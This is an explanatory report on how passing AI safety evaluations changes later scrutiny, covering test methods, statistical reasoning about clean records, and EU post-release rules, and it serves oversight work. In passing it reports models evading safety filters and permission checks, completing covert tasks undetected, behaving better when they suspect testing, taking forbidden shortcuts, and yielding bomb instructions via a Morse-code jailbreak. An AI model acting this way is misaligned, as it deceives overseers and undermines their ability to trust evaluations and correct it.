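# How passing safety evaluations changes the scrutiny an AI model later receives

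## What counts as passing, and what checking can follow?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Companies that develop large general-purpose models run these evaluations before they release a new model, and governments and independent groups run some too. A model passes when the people responsible, who usually work for the developer, conclude that its risks are acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

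After a model passes, its developer can repeat the tests, watch how people use the model, pay outsiders to attack it and investigate what goes wrong. Regulators, researchers and customers can do some of this too. Here, *scrutiny* means all of these activities. A pass gives each of these groups a reason to do less, and a clean record (a run of passes, or of use without known serious incidents) gives them a stronger one. Doing less may be sensible, since skilled testers are scarce and a riskier model may need them more, but it may be a mistake if the pass covered less than people assume or the model's circumstances have since changed.

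How long a pass stays informative depends partly on how developers produce models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a sequence in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so users can get the same model the testers examined. But the tools around the model, the people using it and the tricks attackers know keep changing. A model that kept learning in use would also soon differ from the one that passed.

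### How developers test a model

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try hard to get a dangerous result out of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such tests on a single model, released to the public as Fable with stricter safeguards and to vetted users as Mythos. Anthropic tested how far the model could help with a biological weapon by setting it long virology tasks, counting any score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Specialists also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for help at the level of a world-leading expert.

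Alignment assessments examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do, including whether it deceives users, evades oversight or goes along with misuse when it has the chance. Anthropic runs an automated audit of behaviour and also monitors its own staff's use of a new model. It found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the staff-use outputs it monitored.

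In red-teaming, testers play the adversary and adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. Its uses include testing safeguards, meaning the filters, access controls and trained refusals that should stop harmful use. A trick that gets round a safeguard is called a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that what a red team finds depends on the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, and that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

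Developers commonly publish the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. Some also present the reasoning behind a pass in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Three kinds of pass

Passing a safety evaluation can mean that a model cannot do something dangerous, that it does not tend to do it, or that its safeguards stop it. Anthropic reached all three conclusions about Mythos 5.1, each for a different danger.

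The company judged that the model cannot replace the rare specialists whom a team would need to design a new chemical or biological weapon, because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor and it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company also gave a low rating to the risk that the model might itself act against its developer's intentions. That rating rests largely on how the model behaves rather than on a lack of ability, since Mythos 5.1 is among the company's most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection. For help with *known* weapons, the company assumes that the model has the ability and relies on real-time filters, access controls, rewards for people who report flaws, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. It believes that these make the risk low but not negligible.

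Passing one kind of safety evaluation is poor evidence that a model would pass another. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models choose to do under pressure, found that a model's general capability is largely unrelated to how safely it tends to act. A developer that monitors a model's behaviour less because the model did badly at virology has therefore misread the result.

Showing that a model is unable to do something means proving a negative. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from this that a benchmark score of 99.9% tells an evaluator less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which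 researchers discovered only after release. A new way of drawing out an ability can therefore overturn an earlier finding of inability, and repeating the evaluation with newer methods would catch this.

A finding about a model's tendencies relies on the assumption that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, weakens that assumption, so monitoring real use matters most for these findings. A finding about safeguards holds only while the safeguards keep working, so continued red-teaming is the natural follow-up. If a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Developers do not always decide beforehand what evidence would be sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on evidence that its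 protections against misaligned behaviour are sufficient, partly because the framework listed only "potential" tests.

### The checks that can follow release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a study for NIST, the US standards agency, based on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts later monitoring by aim. Monitoring can check whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure holds up, how humans interact with it, whether it resists attack, whether it complies with the rules and how it affects society at large.

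| Check | What it involves | Who performs it | Who typically pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat evaluation | Running the old tests again, or newer and harder ones | Developer, hired evaluators, government institutes | Developer, or taxpayers for the institutes |
| Monitoring of use | Screening inputs and outputs, reviewing logs | Developer, or the organisation running the system | Whoever runs the system |
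| Bug bounty | Rewarding people who report flaws or jailbreaks | Independent researchers | Developer |
| Outside access and audit | Probing the model, or reviewing documents and procedures | Auditors, academics, civil society groups, regulators | Developer, research funders or taxpayers |
| Incident reporting | Recording harm and tracing its cause | Users and deployers report; developers and authorities investigate | Whoever investigates |
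| Local tests | Trying the model on an organisation's own cases | The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank | The deployer |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access each group usually has to a model. A developer's own teams can examine its internals and training data. Trusted auditors get partial access, and regulators get partial or full access. Outside researchers and users can only send inputs and read outputs. The developer is therefore best placed to judge whether a model needs more checking after it passes, but also has the most to gain from deciding that it doesn't.

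Funding and staff for testing are concentrated around a model's release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The three newest concern testing before deployment. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained of cost, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure, and one remarked that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events". They could not agree on who should do the monitoring. In medicine, where regulation is older, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration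 had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some firms may monitor without a plan, but the figure suggests that limited checking after release is common even among products with no impressive evaluation result that could have led people to relax.

### One model from last test to retirement

Heron is a hypothetical model that its developer runs on its own servers and sells to hospitals and other customers. By the last pre-release test, staff have used it internally for two months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned about this period, because tests tied to public release do nothing about earlier theft of the weights, misuse by employees or misbehaviour by the model during internal use. From the last test onward, Heron could be checked at eight points.

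1. At the final test, Heron turns out weaker than the company's best model, so the testers skip their most expensive trial.
2. In release week the company publishes the pass, and the evaluation team moves on to the next model.
3. In month two, nearly all the monitoring alerts are false alarms. Reviewers start to skim them.
4. In month four, a hospital that had compared every letter drafted by Heron with the patient's notes finds no serious error in 500 letters. Its policy now lets it check one in twenty. This is a step-down rule, which reduces checking after a set number of good results or a set time.
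5. In month six, the developer connects Heron to the web and to customers' files. Such a change could serve as a re-evaluation trigger, an event that obliges someone to assess the model again. The developer decides that the old results still apply.
6. In month nine, Heron 2 comes out. It gets a shorter evaluation because it resembles Heron, and the bug bounty now covers only the newer model.
7. In month fifteen, Heron disappears from the public menu, although some businesses keep it under contract. Outside researchers lose interest.
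8. At retirement, the developer switches Heron off, closes the open incident files and deletes the logs. If Heron 2 has inherited a flaw, nobody can now trace it back.

If the developer had published Heron's weights, the last step would never happen, because copies would keep running where the company could not see them.

### Four routes to less checking

Heron loses scrutiny in four distinct ways, and each leaves different traces for an investigator.

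A rule can permit less checking, as at the hospital. Rules are the easiest route to study because they are written down. Anthropic, for instance, states that it may omit high-effort investigations for some models that do not push the frontier, because the results would probably not change the risk assessment. These investigations include uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task.

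Evaluators can move their budget to the next model, as Heron's do, without anyone having decided that Heron is safe enough to leave alone. Rao and colleagues' list of open questions includes whether re-evaluation should stop once more powerful models are in use.

People can pay less attention while the official amount of checking stays the same, as with the skimmed alerts. This leaves the least evidence, although people sometimes admit to it. A regular reader of system cards wrote in June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that he would "gloss over the things that did not much change" in a 319-page document. By September, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, he was focusing on what had changed because the reports had become so frequent. He is only one reader, and he attributed his skimming to length and repetition rather than to good results.

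A new model can pass partly on the basis of an earlier model's result. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated that model's alignment risk as very low, partly because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. Opus 5 also went through its own behavioural audit and outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Heron with web access is a similar case, because the altered system relies on results from the earlier one.

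### When a reduction is justified

Dropping a check makes people safer if the check could hardly change anyone's decision and its resources would go to a more useful check elsewhere. The next section uses probability to work out how much a clean result should reduce checking. A reduction is justified only if the pass concerned the same danger as the check to be dropped, and the model's tools, users and safeguards are much the same as when it was tested. It also helps if some other check would reveal a mistake in time to correct it. The hospital's sampling might meet these conditions, but connecting Heron to the web without new tests does not, and neither does the unplanned skimming of alerts.

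The amount of checking can be a misleading measure of scrutiny. A developer that replaces fifty hours of reading logs with an automated monitor spends less time checking but may be more likely to notice problems.

Ratings can also change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "very low". By September it had raised the rating one step to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. A company that stops investigating such incidents loses this kind of evidence.

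### What would show that the pass was the cause

If scrutiny of Heron falls steeply in its first year, passing the evaluations may not be the cause. Models receive less testing as they age, lose users and are replaced by newer models, whatever their results were. A safe model also produces fewer incidents, and so fewer investigations, even if people remain just as vigilant.

A convincing test would compare Heron with a model of the same age and popularity that was replaced at about the same time but had failed an evaluation or only narrowly passed. For example, outside testers might spend 400 hours on Heron in its first quarter and 100 hours in the same quarter a year later, a fall of 75%. Over the same period, their hours on a rival that narrowly passed might fall from 400 to 180, or 55%. Age and replacement could then explain about 55 percentage points of Heron's fall, and its comfortable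 pass might explain the other 20.

It is only a candidate, because the narrow result may have increased scrutiny of the rival. A testing plan written before the results came in would help separate the two effects. If the testers had planned 150 hours for each model in that later quarter, Heron received 50 fewer hours than planned after its good result, and the rival received 30 more after its narrow one.

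Such comparisons are hard to make. A model that fails may never be released to the public, so there may be no later scrutiny to measure. Models that narrowly pass make better comparisons, especially when chance in the scoring could have changed the result, but few models score that close to a threshold. The comparison would also have to measure effort, such as hours, staff and access, rather than the number of problems found, which depends on how safe the model is. Developers seldom publish figures on effort. A written rule that allows a test to be skipped because of an earlier result is easier evidence to obtain. It directly establishes the link for that test, but doesn't show how often the test is skipped under the rule.

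## How much less checking does a clean result justify?

A pass justifies the largest cut in checking when an unsafe model would probably have failed. Two short, standard calculations quantify this, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold in AI testing. When an assumption fails, stopping monitoring can be a mistake even if the calculation supports it.

### What a run of clean trials rules out

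Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone uses it. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the odds of the next, n trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can work out how large p would have to be to make such a run implausible. By convention, implausible means a chance below 5%, so the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

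If n independent, representative trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Trials are representative if they have the same mix of requests as real use.

For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 failure in 1,000. If people use Heron 10 million times a day, the clean result is consistent with up to 10,000 harmful answers a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, because the rule gives the highest failure rate consistent with the trials rather than the most likely one.

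| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

When the hospital cut its checks after 500 letters without a serious error, it could be 95% confident only that the serious error rate was below about 1 in 167.

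Thirty million trials is far more than evaluators normally run, but it is only three days of Heron's real use. Real use can therefore supply evidence that testing can't, if someone would notice the failures. If monitors notice one harmful answer in a hundred, 30 million uses without a known incident provide only as much evidence as 300,000 clean trials, and the bound goes back up to 100 failures a day. A company that cuts its monitoring makes its later clean record less informative.

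### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The rule of three uses only whether each answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring what they call each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 99 times in 100 and answers harmfully once, the query's elicitation probability is 1%, but someone who tries it once will probably see a refusal and think it safe.

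Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the worst case gets worse as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes this growth. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach it. Extending the line gives an estimate for queries too rare to have appeared in the test. From 1,000 test queries, for instance, they can estimate the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed.

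Researchers tested this kind of forecasting on several Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts of the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they would encourage a developer to relax its checks.

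The method also detects risk that comes from many queries, each with a small chance of harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though each query looks safe by itself.

A tenfold margin of error is still wide for deciding whether to stop monitoring. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts using less computation to estimate each query's risk, but it used 30% of its 7,725 queries to forecast the other 70%, so its forecasts extend much less far beyond the test data.

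Jones and colleagues suggest running such forecasts on live traffic as well, to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. With this approach, a good result justifies lighter checking until a set date.

### What a pass does to the odds

A developer deciding whether to keep monitoring needs to know how likely it is that the model is unsafe, given that it passed. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

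P(unsafe, given a pass) = P(unsafe) × P(pass, if unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, so the probability that a model is unsafe before testing (the prior) is 10%. Safe models always pass. A strong test that catches 90% of unsafe models lets 10 of them through along with the 900 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 10 in 910 chance of being unsafe, or 1.1%. A weak test that catches 30% lets 70 through, so a model that passes has a 70 in 970 chance of being unsafe, or 7.2%. A developer could truthfully announce a pass on either test, but a pass on the weak one is little evidence that the model is safe.

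Suppose that monitoring costs $1 million and would avert $50 million of loss if the model is unsafe. It pays for itself when the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 1/50, or 2%. If the model has passed the strong test, monitoring would avert an expected loss of about $550,000, so the developer can justify stopping it. If the model has passed only the weak test, monitoring would avert about $3.6 million, and the developer should continue it. The break-even point is a test that catches about 82% of unsafe models.

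Stopping monitoring altogether may still be the wrong choice after the strong test. If a lighter version cost $200,000 and averted half the loss, it would save an expected $275,000 and be worth keeping. If the possible loss were $500 million, the break-even probability would fall to 0.2%, and neither test brings the probability of a loss close to that level.

People with different priors will draw different conclusions from the same test result. Someone who thought beforehand that 30% of such models were unsafe would still put the probability that a model is unsafe at 4.1% after it passed the strong test, and would want to keep monitoring it.

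Developers rarely know what share of unsafe models a test would catch, because they have few known unsafe models to try it on. A developer who thinks its test is equally likely to be the strong one or the weak one should put the probability that a model is unsafe after a pass at 4.3%. Stopping further checks would make financial sense only if the developer were at least about 86% sure that it had the strong test.

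### Repeated tests, new uses and changed models

Passing several tests is better evidence than passing one, but only if the tests don't all miss the same unsafe models. If five weak tests were independent, an unsafe model would pass them all only 17% of the time, and five passes would lower the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to 1.8%, just under the break-even point. If the developer runs the same weak test five times and it misses the same models each time, the probability stays at 7.2%, where it was after one pass. Most real sets of tests fall between these two cases, because the people who write them share ideas about what danger looks like. Combining different methods helps more than adding similar tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

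Users also send requests that no tester thought of. If one request in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the test set, and Heron mishandles half of those, it will produce 5,000 harmful answers a day no matter how many ordinary trials it has passed. More trials of the same sort would tighten the bound but still not cover these requests. Attackers make this worse because they deliberately look for gaps in the testing.

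The model may also change. After the strong test, even a 1% chance that an update has made a safe model unsafe raises the overall probability that the model is unsafe from 1.1% to 2.1%, enough to make monitoring worthwhile again. Models that learn continuously would face this problem constantly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from satisfied users. Users who push back against its refusals usually have legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less, and the original test results no longer reflect how often it refuses. In January 2026 the initiative judged that leading models did not yet learn in this way at scale. It suggested limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it is evaluated again.

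### Training until the tests are passed

The Bayesian calculation assumes that the model is finished before it is tested. But developers often test many versions during training and use the results to decide what to fix. If they keep making fixes until the model passes, the released model will have passed whether it is safe or has only stopped misbehaving in the situations the tests cover.

In the earlier example, the strong test caught 90 of the 100 unsafe models. If developers scrap those 90, only 10 of the 910 models that pass are unsafe, or 1.1%. If developers instead retrain the 90 until they pass, and the retraining fixes 60 but only hides the problem in the other 30, then 40 of the 1,000 models that pass are unsafe, or 4%. For stopping to make sense at the 2% break-even point, retraining would have to fix at least 80 of the 90.

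Developers can keep some test results informative by holding a few tests out of training and running them only at the end. This works best the first time, because if the model fails and goes back for more training, the developer is now using the reserved tests to guide training too. Testers who keep inventing new attacks are harder to train against than a fixed set of questions, but a developer who stops as soon as the testers run out of ideas has selected a model that beats those particular testers. The problem is worse the harder the developer trained against its tests, and outsiders usually can't see how hard that was.

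### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes a pass weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose half of unsafe models recognise the strong test and behave well during it. The test then catches 45% of unsafe models instead of 90%, and a model that passes has a 5.8% probability of being unsafe. The overall pass rate rises only from 91% to 95.5%, so a developer could easily mistake the change for an improvement in its models.

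Recent models often suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In earlier work, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell test scenarios from real use when asked to, and warned that this might undermine its results. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects this awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

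A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It criticizes Anthropic's system card for barely estimating the size or direction of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it measured behaviour. With that line, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, so it shows that the effect can be large but not that it typically is.

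In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models they compared doing worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and that effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. On this evidence, some tests make models look less safe than they are, and passing such a test would be stronger evidence of safety.

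A developer therefore can't adjust test results by a standard amount to account for evaluation awareness. It has to keep monitoring the model after it passes and compare its behaviour in use with its behaviour in tests. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. Months without an alert are reassuring only to the extent that the monitors would have detected misbehaviour.

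### What past safe operation proves

Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear plants have studied for decades what a clean record in use can prove. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a requirement often quoted for civil aircraft: fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. The paper concludes that nobody can confirm that software is this reliable.

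A clean record can support more modest claims, but only about the near future. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a method that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997. It starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After k clean demands (occasions on which the software has to act), the chance that the next m are also clean is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). After 4,602 clean demands, that chance is 99% for the next 46, 90% for the next 500, 82% for the next 1,000 and only 50% for the next 4,603. If a model has a clean first month and ten times as many users in its second, the record used to predict the second month covers far fewer demands than that month will bring.

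Littlewood and Wright also considered what to do when software fails a trial and its developers fix the fault. They showed that keeping the failure in the count and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. Under this rule, a single failure roughly doubles the number of successes needed for 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed, from 4,602 to about 9,200. An evaluator could treat a retrained AI model the same way, by counting the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

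New aircraft can enter service before anyone has confidence in their safety over their whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while a new type might make only about a thousand test flights before certification. Those test flights, together with evidence from how engineers built and checked the software, need to support confidence only in a small fleet's first six months. If there are no failures in that time, this helps to justify another six months with a larger fleet.

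In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turned this practice into a mathematical method for introducing new types of system. Operators start on a limited scale and expand as safe operation accumulates, keeping the risk acceptable at each stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that each stage has a limited "confidence horizon", which is how much future operation the evidence so far can support. An AI developer that offers a new model to all its customers at once skips the early stages, when a mistake would affect the fewest people.

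A clean record loses some of its value when the setting changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has moved to a new area and handled 200 scenarios there without failure. The assessor is fairly confident, but not certain, that the new area is no more dangerous than the old one. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises confidence in the vehicle's safety from 84% to about 90%, and adding more has almost no effect. The remaining doubt is about the new area, so only driving there can reduce it. Heron's months of clean use without web access were similarly limited evidence of its safety once its developer connected it to the web.

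The argument that a system is safe may be wrong, and the chance of that can matter more than the failure rate the argument supports. An expert might be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but be unable to say anything about the remaining 1%. In that case the system could fail every time, so the expert can guarantee only that the overall chance of failure is at most about 1 in 100. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as evidence of how badly assessments made before operation can fail. Early use without failures is valuable because it quickly rules out the worst possibilities, such as a system that fails every time.

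More clean trials can also lower the confidence an assessor can justify. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined systems whose failures may cluster, as when a self-driving car meets sudden bad weather and makes one mistake after another. They calculated the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's prior beliefs. If those beliefs were too weak, the figure eventually fell as clean trials accumulated, because a long run without failures might only mean that the system had not yet met the conditions in which it fails repeatedly. In some cases, a few failures left the assessor more confident than none. A developer that releases a model on weak evidence therefore can't count on months of use without failures to make up for it.

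## What must developers still check after a model passes?

The European Union has the most detailed rules on checking a model after release. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical systems. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their own policies.

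Under these texts, a developer must keep monitoring a model or reporting on its risks after release. But the developer usually has to reassess the model only when it has reason to think that something important has changed, so a model that seems to behave well can go a long time without a new test.

### What continues after release under the EU Code

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official copy and a list of the companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here.

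Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

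Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires companies to monitor each model from the day they put it on the market until they withdraw it, to find out whether its risks have become unacceptable and whether their earlier assessment needs updating. In an accompanying statement, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

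The Code lists eleven methods of monitoring, such as bug bounties, user feedback, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Companies have to take these into account but don't have to use any particular one, so a company could defend having no bug bounty. It would struggle to defend having no monitoring, because the Code requires monitoring to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for its purpose.

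Companies must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model has a chain of thought (its written reasoning), they must share that too. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This access is valuable after a pass because outsiders can look for problems without first persuading the developer that another test is needed. Companies don't have to provide it for a "similarly safe or safer model", an exemption that the next section examines.

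Companies must also keep reporting serious incidents, regardless of a model's record. A company has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

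The company must keep the information it gathers about serious incidents for at least five years. Heron's developer deleted its logs when it retired the model, which might have broken this rule if the logs held evidence about a serious incident. The rule would not have required it to keep ordinary logs in case someone later discovered a flaw.

### When the developer must reassess a model

Before releasing a model, a company that follows the Code sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires the company to state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

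This could be one of the most useful duties in the Code, but much depends on how precisely companies write the conditions. Heron's developer might write that its case for safety fails "if misuse increases significantly", which would leave people to argue later about what counts as significant. It might instead write that the case fails if testers find a jailbreak that works on more than one dangerous request in twenty. Its staff could check that every month, and the AI Office could ask for the results. The public probably couldn't do either, because companies have to publish only a summary of the report, which doesn't have to include these conditions.

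If one of the conditions comes about, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report. The Code gives several other examples of grounds for an update:

- The model's capabilities, its tendencies or the tools available to it have changed materially.
- People are using it, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
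- New developments suggest that the evaluations were misleading, or evaluation methods have materially improved.

An update requires a new full risk assessment. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, adding safeguards and reassessing if they aren't. It doesn't have to repeat any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate.

Besides changes to the model itself, the list includes near misses involving a competitor's similar model and improvements in testing methods, either of which can be enough to prompt another check. After a discovery like the Morse code flaw, for instance, the developers of similar models may have to reconsider whether their own models should have passed.

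The Code is strictest about deliberate changes. If a change undermines the case for safety, the company must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. Access to additional tools is one of the Code's examples, so before connecting Heron to the web, its developer would have had to show that the change was immaterial or assess the model again. If the company didn't plan a change, it only has to complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" of learning about the change.

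The company always makes the first judgement. It must update its report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case has been materially undermined. The AI Office can disagree, but only if it knows enough about what has happened. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The Office has learned more since then, and the European Commission describes a year of technical dialogues with companies before its enforcement powers began. But the Office still depends heavily on companies to notice problems with their own models.

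Between full assessments, companies must run what the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests. These don't have to meet the quality standards for full evaluations. Each company chooses and justifies the trigger points, which might be a date, a rise in the computing power the model uses or its release to a new group of users. If the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely. Choosing a date would make a company retest even an unchanged model, which it might never do if it chose only product changes as triggers.

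The Code also requires companies to review their overall safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate. This review checks the company's procedures and can be done without running new tests on older models.

### An unchanged model in a changed world

The Code has one reporting duty that applies even if nobody notices a problem. A company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies) and affordances (roughly, what its tools and setting allow it to do) haven't changed. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the current model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

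Suppose a model passes in January because it can't carry out a complex cyberattack alone. By July, free software lets several copies of it work together, and criminals have found a reliable jailbreak. Does the company owe the AI Office an updated report even though the model's weights haven't changed?

Whether the report is due depends on what counts as an affordance. The Code doesn't define the term, but an appendix lists "model affordances and other systemic risk sources" together, including access to tools, the number of users, the abilities and motives of attackers, and the vulnerability of the places where people use the model. If all of these are affordances, the model has changed and the report is due. But Measure 7.6 separates changes in how people use a model from changes in its affordances, which suggests a narrower meaning. Under that meaning, a model could have ten times as many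 users as before and still count as unchanged. The Code says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose, assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the broader meaning.

Even on the narrow reading, the company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the new software or the jailbreak has undermined its case for safety. But this duty begins only once the company has noticed one of them. If it had to report every six months, someone would have to look for them.

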